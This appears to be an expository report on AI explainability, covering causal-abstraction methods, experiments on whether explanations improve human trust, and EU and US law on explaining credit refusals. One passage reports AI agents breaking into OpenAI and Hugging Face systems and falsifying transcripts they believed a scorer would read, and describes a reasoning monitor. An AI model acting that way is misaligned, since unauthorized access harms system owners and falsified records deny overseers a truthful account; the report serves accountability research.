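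The score for a single question is very uncertain when it rests on only three concepts. This question's score was estimated at −0.34, with a plausible range from −0.92 to 0.28. The study also used only 30 questions per task, and newer models may behave differently. The hidden influence is easier to establish, because it shows up directly in the changed answers.

The method can only find causes that a person or a language model has named. It might show that the postcode mattered more than income and still miss the unnamed mixture of job gaps, spending and phrasing. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether human concepts describe the computation itself.

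### Matching a network to a simpler model

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a network that adds three numbers to explain how to test for a causal abstraction, a simple causal model whose variables match parts of a network. A person might add the first two and then add the third. The hypothesis that the network does the same has two steps:

S = first number + second number

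answer = S + third number

The researchers first guess which activations hold S. They run the network on (4, 5, 6), where S should be 9, and record those activations. They then run it on (1, 2, 3), where S would normally be 3 and the answer 6, but replace the same activations with the recorded ones. If these activations hold S, the network should now add 9 to the third number, 3, and answer 12.

If the network instead answered 6, that would suggest it doesn't use those activations for this task. An answer of 9 would suggest that they hold only the first number, and 15 that they already hold the full total. The swap therefore tests whether the network uses S, which we couldn't tell just by finding S in the activations.

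A single swap isn't enough, though. The answer would also be 12 if the activations held the sum of the last two numbers, since 1 + 11 = 12, or of the first and third, since 10 + 2 = 12. Taking the activations from (4, 6, 9) separates the three possibilities, which now predict 13, 16 and 15. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report a score, known as interchange intervention accuracy:

score = swaps that give the predicted answer / all swaps tested

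*Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats this score as a measure of how closely a simple model approximates a network. A network can answer every question correctly and still fall short of a perfect score. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four of its possible inputs. Those inputs can be paired in 16 ways, and either of two internal variables can be swapped for each pair, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them give the wrong result, so the score is 26/32, or 81.25%. Further training on the swaps raised the score to 100% without changing the network's answers. Developers may therefore be able to build a network to fit a readable account, instead of having to find one that fits after training.

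When researchers applied the method to real networks, the fit was often partial. Geiger and colleagues used a difficult test of logical relations between sentences. BERT, an early language model, got 88% of the answers right and partly followed the steps of a logical method for the task. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no sign of those steps.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied the method to GPT-2 small, a language model trained here to add three numbers from 1 to 10. A causal model that adds all three numbers at once fitted perfectly at every layer, but it contains no intermediate step, so it explains almost nothing about how the network adds. Simple causal models that first add two of the numbers and then the third are more informative, but they fitted only partly in layers 5 to 11, which suggests that the network doesn't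 move cleanly from one step to the next.

### Several accounts of one network

Even an explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations. One network computed XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simpler operations can be combined in several ways to do this, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

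The researchers tested only two such procedures against the network, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. They also worked in the other direction, looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. They found 85 such parts, with an average of more than 500 valid interpretations each. Most of these accounts were incompatible with one another because they differed on which steps the network took or where in the network it took them.

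Slightly larger networks had far more valid accounts. The number fell, however, when the researchers trained one network to compute several functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models perform many different tasks, so the problem might be milder in them, but nobody can list all the possible explanations of a network that size. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to them.

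They also ask whether it matters which account people use. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. If people only want to predict or control a network, any account that lets them do so may be good enough.

Whether this matters to the loan applicant depends on where the accounts disagree. If the postcode turned an approval into a refusal in every account that fits, she can ignore their disagreements about which layer did what. But suppose the model uses the postcode as a sign of default rates in one account and as a sign of ethnicity in another. If both accounts pass every swap that researchers have tried, a regulator doesn't yet know how the model is using the postcode. Researchers then need to find cases where the two accounts predict different answers, like (4, 6, 9) for the sums.

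*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a simple model and a network agree under every matching intervention, we may still not know where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one mapping can link the same network to the same simple model. This matters more to an auditor than to the applicant, because an auditor who plans to monitor or remove a particular variable needs to know where it is.

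### Mappings that can fit anything

The addition example assumed that S has its own set of activations. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many shared units, so researchers transform the activations mathematically before looking for it, much as one might turn a map until the streets line up with the page. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for instance whether the objects match in both pairs. Earlier research found no units that stood for "the first pair matches", but a simple rotation of the activations revealed the variable.

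If researchers may use any transformation they like, the method stops being informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task. Their proof relies on assumptions they consider reasonable, including that no layer loses information about the input.

Their experiments went further than the proof by including networks that couldn't do the task. The networks had to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The researchers proposed an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, it scored 100% on untrained language models. These had random weights, so they can't have learned a procedure for handling names. The procedure must have come from the transformation,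 which the researchers had trained to make the swaps succeed.

One reply is to allow only simple transformations, such as rotations and similar linear mappings. These came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, so a high score with a linear mapping is informative. With this restriction, though, researchers will miss any variable that a network stores in a more complicated way. Some small networks do store variables that way, but the 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues reports no known case in a large language model trained in the usual way.

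Another reply is to require that the mapping work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, meaning that it fits particular cases and may fail on others. But this requirement is only a limited safeguard, because they already calculated the scores in their experiments on examples that the transformation hadn't seen in training. A better safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the real network, the score isn't evidence of what the real one learned.

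### Concepts that have no name

Researchers may find a variable with a simple mapping and confirm it with swaps, but still be unable to say what it stands for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for human concepts that machines should learn and machine concepts that people should learn. A useful word would apply in many situations but still convey something precise.

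They demonstrated the idea with one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes them more varied. Because both words concern ideas people already have, they show only that a new word can help people control a model. Showing that people can learn a concept from a model is harder.

Chess provides some evidence that people can learn a network's concepts from examples, before anyone has words for them. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked in its activations for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. They gave four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts and showed them the moves AlphaZero preferred. The grandmasters then did better on new positions involving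 the same concepts. The result is only suggestive, because the study had just four players and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Grandmasters have spent most of their lives studying chess, but a loan applicant can't be expected to train for weeks to understand a refusal, and she may not need to. Even if the bank's model relies on a spending pattern that has no name and can't be put in ordinary words, an expert can still find out which changes to her application would remove it, and whether it is more common among one ethnic group than another. The expert can then explain those findings in ordinary words.

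### How much an explanation can leave out

A more complete account of a network is usually harder to understand. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) measures this on a small scale in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about two people and a gift. Munigety broke the activations down into features and picked out 15 that each responded strongly to a particular name. These 15 are easy to understand, but they accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, while the full set of features accounted for 99.7%.

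Removing one of the readable features made the model less likely to choose the corresponding name. But when Munigety removed all 15 at once, the model still got 98% of the sentences right. An explanation based on those features would therefore name real influences, but ones the model mostly didn't need. The features that responded most selectively to one name also tended to have less effect on the answer, so the easiest features to label weren't the most important ones. This was one researcher's experiment on a small, old model, and the variation a feature accounts for isn't the same as its influence. Still, an expert who reports only the causes she can name may be leaving out most of the important ones.

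Some philosophers think an explanation can leave things out, or even get them wrong, and still help people understand. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods" for the idealized models that scientists use to understand the world. He argues that a simplified model of an opaque system can also help people understand it, provided the model suits the person using it. He also describes a more cautious position, which holds that the central claims must be true and only the peripheral ones may be false.

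A simplification can even be more useful than an exact description. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that nearly always follows a simple procedure but gives a wrong answer for one input. An exact description would include the exception as part of what the network does. The simpler one lets people say that the network wrongly treated two different things as the same, which helps explain the wrong answer.

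The cautious position fits causal explanations best if "central" means central to the question someone asked. A simplified explanation is then true enough when it answers that question correctly and nothing it leaves out would change the answer. Researchers can check this by intervening on the causes the explanation names, as they did for Claude's sum of 36 and 59, and on those it is most likely to have left out.

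In the loan example, the applicant wants to know why the model refused her instead of approving her. "Mainly because of your postcode" is true enough, but "because of your postcode" would be too strong if she took it to mean that moving house would guarantee approval. "Low income" is just as easy to understand, but it is too inaccurate even for a simplified explanation. If a regulator asks whether the model uses the postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, the explanation that satisfied the applicant leaves out what the regulator needs to know.

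## Do explanations make people's trust more accurate?

An explanation can be true and answer a person's question without helping them decide when to rely on the model. To test whether explanations help, researchers give people a model's answers, some right and some wrong, and record which ones they accept.

### Two rates of acceptance

A single measure of trust can't establish whether that trust is warranted, so researchers need two:

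acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / all right answers

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

Suppose the loan officer reviews 100 of the model's recommendations, 50 right and 50 wrong, once without explanations and once with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
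| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| All recommendations accepted | 50% | 70% |
| Correct decisions by the officer | 30 + 30 = 60 | 40 + 20 = 60 |

The explanations led the user to accept ten more correct recommendations and ten more wrong ones, so she trusted the model more but her decisions were no better.

Her accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. If 90 of the 100 recommendations were right, the same two rates would give her 54 + 6 = 60 correct decisions without explanations and 72 + 4 = 76 with them. She would improve only because she agreed more often with a model that is usually right. Accepting every recommendation without reading it would give her 90 correct decisions.

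In an experiment reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI system had extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three passages that a search method ranked as most relevant, and a third saw a language model's explanation of the answer.

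| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| All answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The last two rows follow from the first two if exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, the explanation group accepted (80.8 + 86.5 − 30) / 140 = 98% of the right answers. The groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the people who read explanations missed more than half of the errors. They also worked fastest and trusted the extraction system most.

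Irons and colleagues told the model to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The people who read its explanations couldn't open the article. The experiment therefore measures how a persuasive argument affects readers who have nothing to compare it with.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller effect of the same kind in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance. The researchers gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with a model's answers, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

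### Summaries and full reasoning

Many commercial systems now display a summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps. In this preregistered study, 559 people each worked on ten logic problems like those on the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with a chatbot that got five right.

| | Answer only | Answer and summary | Full reasoning |
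|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Summaries raised trust by about a fifth of a point without improving performance. Full reasoning raised trust by nearly as much, and the people who saw it solved fewer problems. They didn't notice they were doing worse, so they overestimated their scores more than any other group.

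The result for summaries is more secure than the one for full reasoning, because the summary and answer-only groups both used GPT-5. GPT-5 doesn't reveal its full reasoning, so the researchers used a smaller OpenAI model for the third group. They matched the two models on the ten answers, but people could also ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have handled less well. The third group also had to press a button to see the answer. The lower score could be due to any of these differences or to the length of the text. About 10% of that group complained that the reasoning was long or confusing, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. Another 35% said they mostly took their answers from the chatbot, compared with 28% of those who saw summaries.

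Full reasoning did better in a smaller study. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people with a secondary education to judge the model DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of the participants to solve. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones.

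| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument but not for the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. Only the arguments for and against noticeably raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Even that result is uncertain, because each figure rests on about 100 judgements by 25 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of seven points.

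The participants also said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% of the full reasoning traces. But a different model had written the arguments after seeing R1's answers, so they couldn't have been based on R1's own computation. Palod and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Sharma and others, in which people who saw one response at a time trusted unfaithful explanations as much as genuine ones. Readers in these studies seem to have judged explanations by how plausible they were.

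### Which sentence led to which

People who read a chain of thought usually form a view of how one step led to the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) compared these views with measurements of which steps depended on which. They used reasoning that DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen model had written for simple school maths problems. To test whether a sentence depended on an earlier one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the others and had the model generate the later one again, always using the most probable token to remove randomness. If the new sentence meant something different, the original had depended on the deleted one.

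Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question listed four earlier sentences, only one of which had affected the later sentence. Participants chose the correct one 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%, and neither experience with AI nor extra time made a difference. When at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, they were right only 40% of the time.

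In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model restated this, added some remarks and then wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." According to the measurement, that sentence depended on the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although a reader would naturally trace it to the restatement. Without that remark, the model started planning what to work out first instead.

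The example also shows a limit of the test. Deleting the restatement changed nothing because the problem already gave the length of a sprint. Deleting the remark changed what the model wrote next, but not any fact in the calculation. A reader who picked the restatement would therefore be wrong about what prompted the sentence but right about how the argument works. The study is good evidence that people can't tell from the text how each sentence influenced the next. It didn't test whether they could tell what had determined the final answer, and they might have done better at that. Accuracy also differed by model, at 38% for DeepSeek and 21%, below chance, for Qwen.

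Reasoning that is useful to a model may be hard for people to follow. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) reports that training other models on R1's raw reasoning improved their accuracy most, but people rated that reasoning the hardest to understand. People found correct steps generated by an algorithm the easiest to understand, though these were the least useful for training.

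### What readers catch

Readers who can't follow how a text was produced may still notice errors in it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image, a short scenario and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in the scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted flaws in most of the reasoning. Readers reported an error in 69% of cases with a contradiction, 66% with an invented detail and 39% with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of cases where the reasoning was sound.

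Confident words such as "definitely" made people less likely to report errors but barely changed their agreement or trust. Trust was closely correlated with agreement with the verdict, and people who agreed reported fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less careful, or spotting an error may have made them disagree.

The low rate at which people notice missing steps is a problem for the loan officer. The explanation "low income" is consistent with the application form and contains nothing invented, but it leaves out the postcode. She would notice the omission only if she already suspected that the postcode had played a part.

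Layout also affects how well people find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats and kept only the problems it got right in all six. They planted a single error in some of the solutions and showed the solutions to 50 people recruited in university classes.

| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located | Willingness to rely, 1 to 5 |
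|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| Ordered subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| Reusable template | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

People liked the plan format best, but they located far more errors in a plain chain of thought, which they also found easiest to understand. Even when a solution moved openly from making a plan to carrying it out, 40% of readers failed to identify any change of approach. In every format, readers agreed little about which step mattered most.

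Lim and colleagues emphasize that the preferred formats caused more false alarms. The evidence for this is weak because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap between 8% and 21% is probably two people versus five. The formats differed much more in how well people located errors, though this may partly reflect where the researchers could plant an error in each format.

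### Explanations that readers can check

Several experiments reduced misplaced reliance. In Kim and colleagues' study, some answers came with links to sources instead of an explanation. The links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78% to 68%, so people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 77%.

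People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation visibly contradicted itself (70% of the time, compared with 83% when it was consistent). For example, one explanation claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and the researchers hadn't added the contradictions deliberately, so something else about those three questions may have contributed to the difference.

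In a fact-checking study that Sun describes, explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with having none. Participants could also see evidence, and their comments suggest that they often used it to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) reports that people judged a model's reasoning more accurately when they could move through it step by step with playback controls and a summary of the problem. They were best at judging whether the reasoning was right and finding the faulty step when the interface drew the reasoning as a graph.

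In all these cases, readers had something to test the answer against, whether a source, a pair of numbers or a single step they could examine on its own. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) had proposed that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Its clearest example is a maze. Finding a route takes time, but once a program has drawn one, anyone can see at a glance whether it crosses a wall. A list of how much each factor influenced a decision usually doesn't let people check whether the decision was right. Verification can also work in only one direction, since a valid route proves that the maze has a solution but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that it has none.

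The condition explains why the explanations in Irons and colleagues' study did harm while the retrieved passages didn't. It doesn't fit the arguments for and against as well, because people who couldn't solve the problems may not have been able to check either one, even though the arguments gave them a reason to doubt.

A check helps only if people carry it out, and 189 of the 308 participants in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful to begin with, and even they usually got these questions wrong. The sources in this study were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links a model provides.

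### Faithful but misleading, unfaithful but useful

Most of these experiments didn't measure whether the explanations were faithful, but they suggest that a faithful explanation isn't always useful to a reader. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant because it has wrongly calculated that the repayments would take up 45% of her income. If it writes a confident paragraph saying that she couldn't afford the loan, the explanation is faithful because it gives the real cause of the refusal. The loan officer may still accept the wrong decision, because the paragraph is convincing and gives the officer no figures to check.

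Now suppose the postcode caused the refusal, and the model made up the calculation afterwards to justify it. This explanation is unfaithful, but it states the income, the repayments and the resulting 45%. The officer can check these against the application form, find that the true figure is 15%, and approve the loan without learning what caused the refusal. If the figures had been correct, the same check would have led her to uphold the refusal without discovering the postcode's influence.

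## What must be open to inspection before trust is warranted?

If a loan officer checks a model's refusal by recalculating the repayments, she has checked only that figure, and the refusal could still have been based on the applicant's postcode. She could ask for evidence that the model is usually right, a simpler model that she can read in full, or a record of the reasoning behind the refusal. Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about which of these would justify relying on the model. The law already settles part of the question for lenders.

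### A tested record

*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that doctors should judge a diagnostic system by its tested accuracy, even if nobody can explain its diagnoses. Medicine already treats drugs this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence from patients justified both. Theories about mechanisms often turn out to be incomplete or wrong, so a hospital that chose an explainable system over a more accurate one could harm patients for an explanation that may not be correct.

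Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, question the view that nobody can assess the trustworthiness of a complex system. If accurate systems have to be complex, this view oddly implies that greater accuracy makes a system harder to trust, whereas they think accuracy should count in a system's favour.

In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) base a similar position on a theory of knowledge. On their account, a doctor is justified in believing a result if the process behind it reliably gives true results, even if she can't follow that process. Evidence of reliability includes tests of the software against its design and against real cases, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the system's history of successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in a diagnosis doesn't by itself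 justify a treatment, which also depends on what the patient values.

On this view the model's self-explanation hardly matters, but someone has to find out which answers were right. A bank can do this only for the loans it makes. Say it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and 35 of the 700 (5%) default. The bank has no record of whether the other 300 would have repaid, so a model that refused good applicants because of their postcodes could have the same default rate. To detect this, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, and accept the losses.

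Average accuracy can also be much higher than accuracy for a particular group. A diagnostic system that is right for 97% of 900 patients and 77% of another 100 is right for 873 + 77 = 950 of them, or 95% overall. A patient in the smaller group who relied on the overall figure would trust the system too much.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a decision rests on acceptable grounds. Postcodes may predict defaults quite well, but a bank that used them as a stand-in for ethnicity could be accurate and still discriminate. Tested reliability is therefore most convincing as a basis for trust where mistakes soon come to light and only the correctness of the answer matters. Mittelstadt similarly accepts that people may not need to know how a system reached its output when errors have little impact or predictive performance is the only concern. Neither is true of lending, where errors can seriously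 affect applicants and the grounds for a decision also matter.

### Models simple enough to read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read directly. A separate explanation of an opaque model can't be right in every case, because then it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person can't tell that it is wrong.

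Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data consist of well-organised, meaningful entries. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, can draw on more than 130 factors. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. A short set of rules also makes clerical errors easier to catch, because the defendant can see which entries counted.

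A readable loan model might work like this:

- two points if the repayments would exceed 40% of income
- one point for less than a year in the current job
- one point for a missed payment in the past year
- refuse at three points or more

One applicant's repayments would take 45% of her income, and she started her job six months ago, so she scores three. She can work out that either a smaller loan or another six months in the job would have brought her below the limit. Nobody has to ask the model for its reasons, and her postcode can't have affected the score.

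Lenders could realistically use a readable model instead of an opaque one. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO and several universities ran a contest to build an opaque model of home-equity borrowers and then explain it. Rudin's team found that a readable model was about as accurate and submitted that instead.

However, as Mittelstadt notes, a person can comprehend a whole model only if it is relatively simple, with few features and interactions. A model that simple cannot process a letter in which an applicant explains a gap in her employment. A bank could have a language model extract the facts from such letters and let the points system decide. The postcode might still affect the decision, for instance if the language model labelled gaps "unexplained" more often for people from certain areas. But the officer could compare each extracted fact with the letter, which is much easier than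 checking an overall verdict.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that complex models can be explained. In their view, a complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. People can then derive from it one that is easier to understand, though it may cover only part of the model or only approximate it. Rudin's objection still applies to the approximations, since one that is good on average may be wrong for this applicant. The bank can answer the objection for a particular refusal by testing that refusal, as the analyst did with the postcode.

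### Reasoning that others can examine

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems undermine accountability if people can't monitor them, and that making these systems more capable must not make them harder to scrutinize. They wrote after a series of incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into computer systems. In the best-known case, agents inside OpenAI spent several days gaining unauthorized access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

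To establish accountability after an agent has done harm, investigators need to know whether it followed an instruction, misunderstood one or formed a plan of its own, because the answer affects who is responsible and what has to change. A good average record doesn't help them determine this, and an agent that works for days on unfamiliar tasks may not have a relevant record anyway. Nor could a short list of readable rules replace such an agent. Its reasoning is then one of the few things that investigators can examine.

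According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI reported that the monitor it now uses to read such reasoning was not running at the time, but would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is good evidence for keeping reasoning readable, although it rests on the company's own estimate.

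The transcripts were imperfect evidence, however. The agents believed a scorer would read the transcripts and had researched how to falsify or delete them. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. METR also couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Nobody could rerun the episode with one detail changed, the method the analyst used to discover the effect of the postcode. Henry adds that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

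For accountability, investigators need unaltered records and a working copy of the model as well as readable text, so that they can test whether the model's written reasons had any effect on its output.

### The charge of a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that calls for transparency often hold machines to a higher standard than people. A judge has to give reasons for a ruling, and an appeal court reviews those reasons without investigating the mental process that led to them. Juries usually give no reasons. They argue that if people can exercise power on these terms, it is unfair to reject a machine because nobody can trace its inner workings. According to Erasmus and colleagues, London, among others, makes a similar comparison with human decision-makers.

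The charge is persuasive against anyone who demands a complete account of a network's computation. It is weaker, for two reasons, against anyone who demands that a bank identify the factor that made the difference.

One reason to hold models to a higher standard of transparency than people is scale. Loan officers have different prejudices, so an applicant refused unfairly by one may succeed with another. But if fifty banks buy the same model, she will face the same prejudice at each one. *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) also defends a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

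The other reason is that a stricter check is much easier to run on a machine. Within minutes, an analyst can give a model the same application with a new postcode and no memory of the first version, which nobody can do with a human officer. So it isn't unfair to require this check for models, even though it's impossible for people.

### What European law requires

An Austrian telephone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it. The EU's highest court decided the dispute, case C-203/22, in February 2025.

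According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on a judgment by the Court of Justice of the European Union, a company that uses automated credit assessment must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm doesn't satisfy this duty, because it is neither concise nor intelligible enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. A country can't have a general rule that excludes access to trade secrets.

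The words "actually applied" in effect require a faithful explanation. In the loan example, "low income" would not meet that requirement, because raising the income hardly changed the result. If the model cited the postcode, its explanation might satisfy part of the duty, but the bank would have to test it before vouching for it. A language model reads the whole form, so in a sense it uses every entry, and the bank has to measure which entries mattered to say how the model used them.

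The Court also suggested that a company could appropriately explain a decision by telling the customer how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The analyst's table does this, since it shows refusals falling from 80% to 30% with a different postcode. But the Court did not require this kind of explanation in every case.

BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the federation of European consumer organisations, argues that an explanation must let people recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. An explanation that left out the postcode would leave this applicant without her best evidence of discrimination.

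The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, but it may still apply when an officer signs the refusal, if that officer nearly always follows the model. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated the agency's score as a decision in itself where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Where a person has more real influence, Article 86 of the EU AI Act may apply instead.

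Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as set out by the AI Act Service Desk, lets a person affected by certain decisions obtain a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation using the AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including assessing people's credit. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, which BEUC takes to include cases where the GDPR's right to an explanation applies.

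A self-explanation can't cover all of this. The application form doesn't show whether the officer follows the model's recommendations or often overrules them, so the bank has to describe the system's part in the procedure. The model could draft an account of the decision's main elements, but its draft might leave out the most important one, the postcode.

### When Article 86 applies

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the AI Omnibus, an amending law that took effect a few days earlier, left that date unchanged except for provisions with their own dates. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended list of dates, doesn't include Article 86 among the exceptions, so on paper the right already applies.

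A loan applicant may have to wait to use her right to an explanation under Article 86. The Omnibus postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The dates alone don't settle whether Article 86 applies before then. A bank could argue that it doesn't, because the bank's system isn't yet legally high-risk. The applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed the classification rules and the duties on companies but chose not to postpone her right.

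Another provision could matter for longer. Under the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private bank that installed its loan system in 2027 and never significantly changed its design might therefore never have to explain its decisions to anyone under Article 86, although the GDPR could still require it to.

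### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law required lenders to explain refusals long before language models existed. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses an application must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender cannot simply cite its internal policies or say that she failed to reach the required score.

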